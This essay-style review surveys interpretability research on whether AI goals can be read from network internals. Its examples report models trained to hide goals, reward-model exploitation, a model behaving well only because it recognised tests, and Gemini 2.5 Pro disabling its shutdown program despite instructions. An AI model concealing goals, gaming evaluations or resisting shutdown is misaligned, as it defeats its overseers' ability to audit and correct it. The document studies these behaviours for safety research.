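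According to these accounts, a language model first learns to write in the voices of many characters by training on a vast amount of text. Fine-tuning on bad advice then strengthens the voices of characters who would give such advice, and these characters also recommend crimes.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tested the idea on four smaller models with public weights. After fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, the models gave misaligned answers between 17 and 35 per cent of the time. In one model, raising a single feature made 62 per cent of answers misaligned without any training on harmful advice. Raising randomly chosen features had almost no effect. But only a fifth of the features that looked relevant produced misalignment when raised, and how much a feature had risen in fine-tuning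 did not predict how strong its effect was. In two of the models, lowering the feature that had produced the most misalignment when raised did not remove misalignment in every case.

That last result matters because raising a feature shows only that it can produce the behaviour. Pressing the brake stops a car, but a stopped car may have run out of petrol. Lowering a feature in a model that already misbehaves is better evidence because it tests whether that model's misbehaviour depends on the feature.

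Vetter and colleagues also looked for the source of the features by searching a million web pages for text that strongly activated them. They found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those pages did not reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did. So the explanation in terms of characters leaves out some effect of the training data's form.

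Nadaf, an independent researcher, looked for the persona in a 14-billion-parameter model before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model the same answers under two instructions, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful. The differences in the model's activations gave a small set of directions that were largely the same across four unrelated subjects. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing an equal number of random directions had no effect. Adding them to the original model made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned.

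This is good evidence that the persona was there beforehand, but it comes from one model, and two results complicate it. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it may have blocked that learning and not just its spread to other behaviour. And when Nadaf fine-tuned the same model on Betley's code, the version presented as course material did not produce less misconduct than the plain one (4.5 to 8.0 per cent of answers, against 1.8 to 5.2), so the difference that had made the original finding so striking did not appear.

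The three studies explain fairly well why narrow training has broad effects, but they explain much less about why a model gives a particular answer. Someone who knows that the toxic persona is active can predict the tone of a reply and perhaps that it will recommend something illegal, but not whether it will recommend bank robbery or fraud. Wang and colleagues found that different features produce different kinds of misconduct, and that no single feature reproduced the pattern of any fine-tuned model. They describe their understanding of how the features lead to behaviour as limited. A persona is also less definite than a goal. The maze network's grids mark a place the network heads for, while the persona feature marks a kind of character, who might have many different goals.

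### Looking for a goal that nobody has described

Wang and colleagues say their case was relatively easy. They already knew what the misconduct was, could reproduce it easily, and could compare the model before and after a short fine-tuning. Someone checking a new AI system for unwanted goals may have none of these advantages.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, describes a harder version that Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tried in 2025. One team trained a language model to exploit known flaws in the reward model, the program that scores a model's answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. Other teams, not told the objective, then examined the model with behavioural tests, interpretability tools and searches of its training data. Several found the objective and the specific flaws the model exploited. The team that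 had no access to the training data failed to find the objective.

The audit showed that people can uncover a hidden goal, but it is weaker evidence that they can do so from a network's internal parts. Someone who learns what a clock is for from the clockmaker's notes has not worked it out from the wheels. Sparse autoencoders did help, though. *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, a statement by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, lists extracting a hidden goal among their successful uses.

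Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with an AI agent as the auditor. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, a secret loyalty to some country or opposition to AI regulation, and trained them not to confess. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most trials it had one extra tool. At the end of each investigation it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if one of them was right.

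| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many answers that begin with words chosen for the model | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

With the three best tools, a second AI system writes a variety of prompts and the auditor reads the results, without looking inside the model. Tools that read or change activations raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder training against confession. They made almost no difference with models that had learned from examples of the behaviour. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit with any type of model.

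The auditor is partly to blame. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that revealed accurate clues when tested alone often failed to help the auditing agent, because it used the tools too little, could not tell the clues from noise, or did not turn the clues into a hypothesis. A better auditor might therefore do more with the same tools. The results still show that an auditor can read every activation in a network and be far from knowing what the network is trying to do.

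### What sparse autoencoders leave out

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) divides an autoencoder's error, like the 0.2 in the example, into a part that a simple linear formula can predict from the activations and a part that it cannot. In autoencoders with larger dictionaries, the first part was smaller, but the second stayed roughly constant. Enlarging the dictionary may therefore never be enough to account for all of a network's activity.

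Nobody can check directly whether the features an autoencoder finds are the ones the model uses, because nobody has a list of the right ones. So in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data made from features they had chosen. The autoencoders recovered only 9 per cent of those features.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether autoencoders help to detect users who want to do harm. They compared them with a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations whose weights researchers fit to labelled examples. Some test requests used tricks for getting past a model's safeguards that the training examples did not contain. The linear probe was nearly perfect even on these. A detector that used one autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. One that used about 20 features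 could, but did distinctly worse on the new tricks. A linear probe also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations than on the activations themselves, so the autoencoder was probably discarding information that mattered.

Smith and colleagues do not know whether the autoencoders missed the concept of harmful intent or whether the model has no single concept of that kind. They moved most of their effort elsewhere but do not call the method useless. They had used it to find, for example, that their harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant ways such as final brackets. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods could match autoencoders even at spotting this sort of fault.

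Because of these failures, a researcher who finds no feature for deception in an autoencoder has learned very little about whether the model deceives people. The failures do not invalidate the persona experiments, in which steering the persona features changed the behaviour but steering random features did not.

An explanation also has to show how features affect one another. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced these effects in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku by replacing part of the model with a more readable substitute that has 30 million features. In one experiment, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line, which ended in "rabbit". Suppressing those features and adding one for another word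 changed how the line was likely to end, but only when done at the line break.

This is goal-directed behaviour on a very small scale. A state inside the network represents the end of the line and helps determine how the model gets there. Lindsey and colleagues found such a state in only about half of the poems they examined. They say their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of all the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Their diagrams also contain uninterpretable "error nodes", which stand for whatever the readable substitute gets wrong.

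### The field in late 2026

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a recent survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that current methods explain only a fraction of what models do. They think that turning a network into something people can understand always loses information, and that nobody knows how much is lost or how important it is. The more detailed methods also require a lot of computing. Training a readable substitute for a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of hours on specialised chips, and the largest models are far bigger.

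Even small networks can be hard to explain conclusively when researchers can inspect every weight, as they could in a case Barez and colleagues describe. The networks had learned to carry out group operations, which are rules for combining things, such as following one rotation with another. In 2023 one team proposed an explanation of how these networks work. In 2024 a second team called that explanation incomplete and proposed another, and in 2025 a third team argued that both were incomplete and offered a broader one.

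Some prominent researchers have therefore lowered their aims. Google DeepMind's team writes in *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* that near-complete reverse-engineering of networks still feels "far out of reach", though it can't rule out that more time and money would change this. Neel Nanda, who helped found the field and works at DeepMind, once hoped for a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, Nanda now considers the most ambitious version of that hope "probably dead" because of technical and practical barriers. Neither the team nor Nanda claims that networks contain anything beyond their arithmetic.

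Even a very partial understanding of a model can help researchers correct a misleading test. According to the DeepMind statement, Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and measured a misalignment rate of zero, but the model was behaving well because it had become good at recognising tests. Researchers found a direction in its activations that corresponded to this recognition, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8 per cent.

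### Chemistry in 1925 and AI now

Broad suspected that nobody would ever deduce the properties of silver chloride, and Havlík thinks that nobody can "in principle" deduce a network's abilities from its neurons. Both treat a missing explanation as a sign of a limit, though Broad is more cautious. Chemists in 1925 had short, intelligible accounts of compounds, such as Lewis's shared pairs of electrons, but did not know the basic law behind them. AI engineers are in almost the opposite position. They know the basic rule exactly, because they wrote it, but have few short accounts of what a trained network does with it.

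If better calculations of the hydrogen bond had kept falling short of its measured strength, physicists would have had good reason to look for a missing force. The part of an autoencoder's error that stays constant looks similar, but it consists of activations that the network's own arithmetic produces, so the shortfall is in the autoencoder's dictionary. Of the four things people might mean when they say that goals escape mechanistic accounts, failures like this support only the two milder ones, that there may be no shortcut to finding out what a system will do and that goals may explain its behaviour better than components do.

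Success is also harder to define. Heitler and London's rough calculation was a breakthrough because nobody had been able to derive the bond from the electrical forces. Anyone can already get a network's behaviour from its weights by running it, so the equivalent for goals would be a short account of an internal state that predicts what a system will do in new situations. The account of the 11 grids in the maze network comes closest, but it only partly explains one of the network's two goals.

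The success with the chemical bond shows that an explanation can be missing for decades and then be found, which is a reason to distrust arguments like Broad's. It is only weak evidence that researchers will find the missing mechanistic accounts of goal-directed behaviour in AI. Newton published his law of gravity in 1687, and there is still no usable general formula for how three bodies move under it, so astronomers calculate their paths in small steps. Chemistry is a mixed precedent, since physicists found the law for all molecules and a precise solution for hydrogen, while large molecules still need rough approximations. But AI researchers have experimental advantages that chemists lacked. They can copy a network, change one number in it and run it again under identical conditions, as Mini and colleagues did.

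Even a complete mechanistic account might not end talk of goals. Chemists still explain reactions by bonds a century after physicists explained the bond, because bonds are a useful level for thinking about reactions. Something similar happened when the DeepMind team investigated an apparent wish to survive in Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model. The model was working through a list of maths problems when it learned that it would be shut down if it asked for the next one. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown program, even after being explicitly asked to allow the shutdown.

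The team began with the simplest method, reading the model's written reasoning. The reasoning suggested that the model was confused, because it could not both finish the problems and let itself be shut down. When they told the model that the shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied. They explained the behaviour and ruled out a more alarming explanation by considering only aims and instructions, without examining the model's activations.
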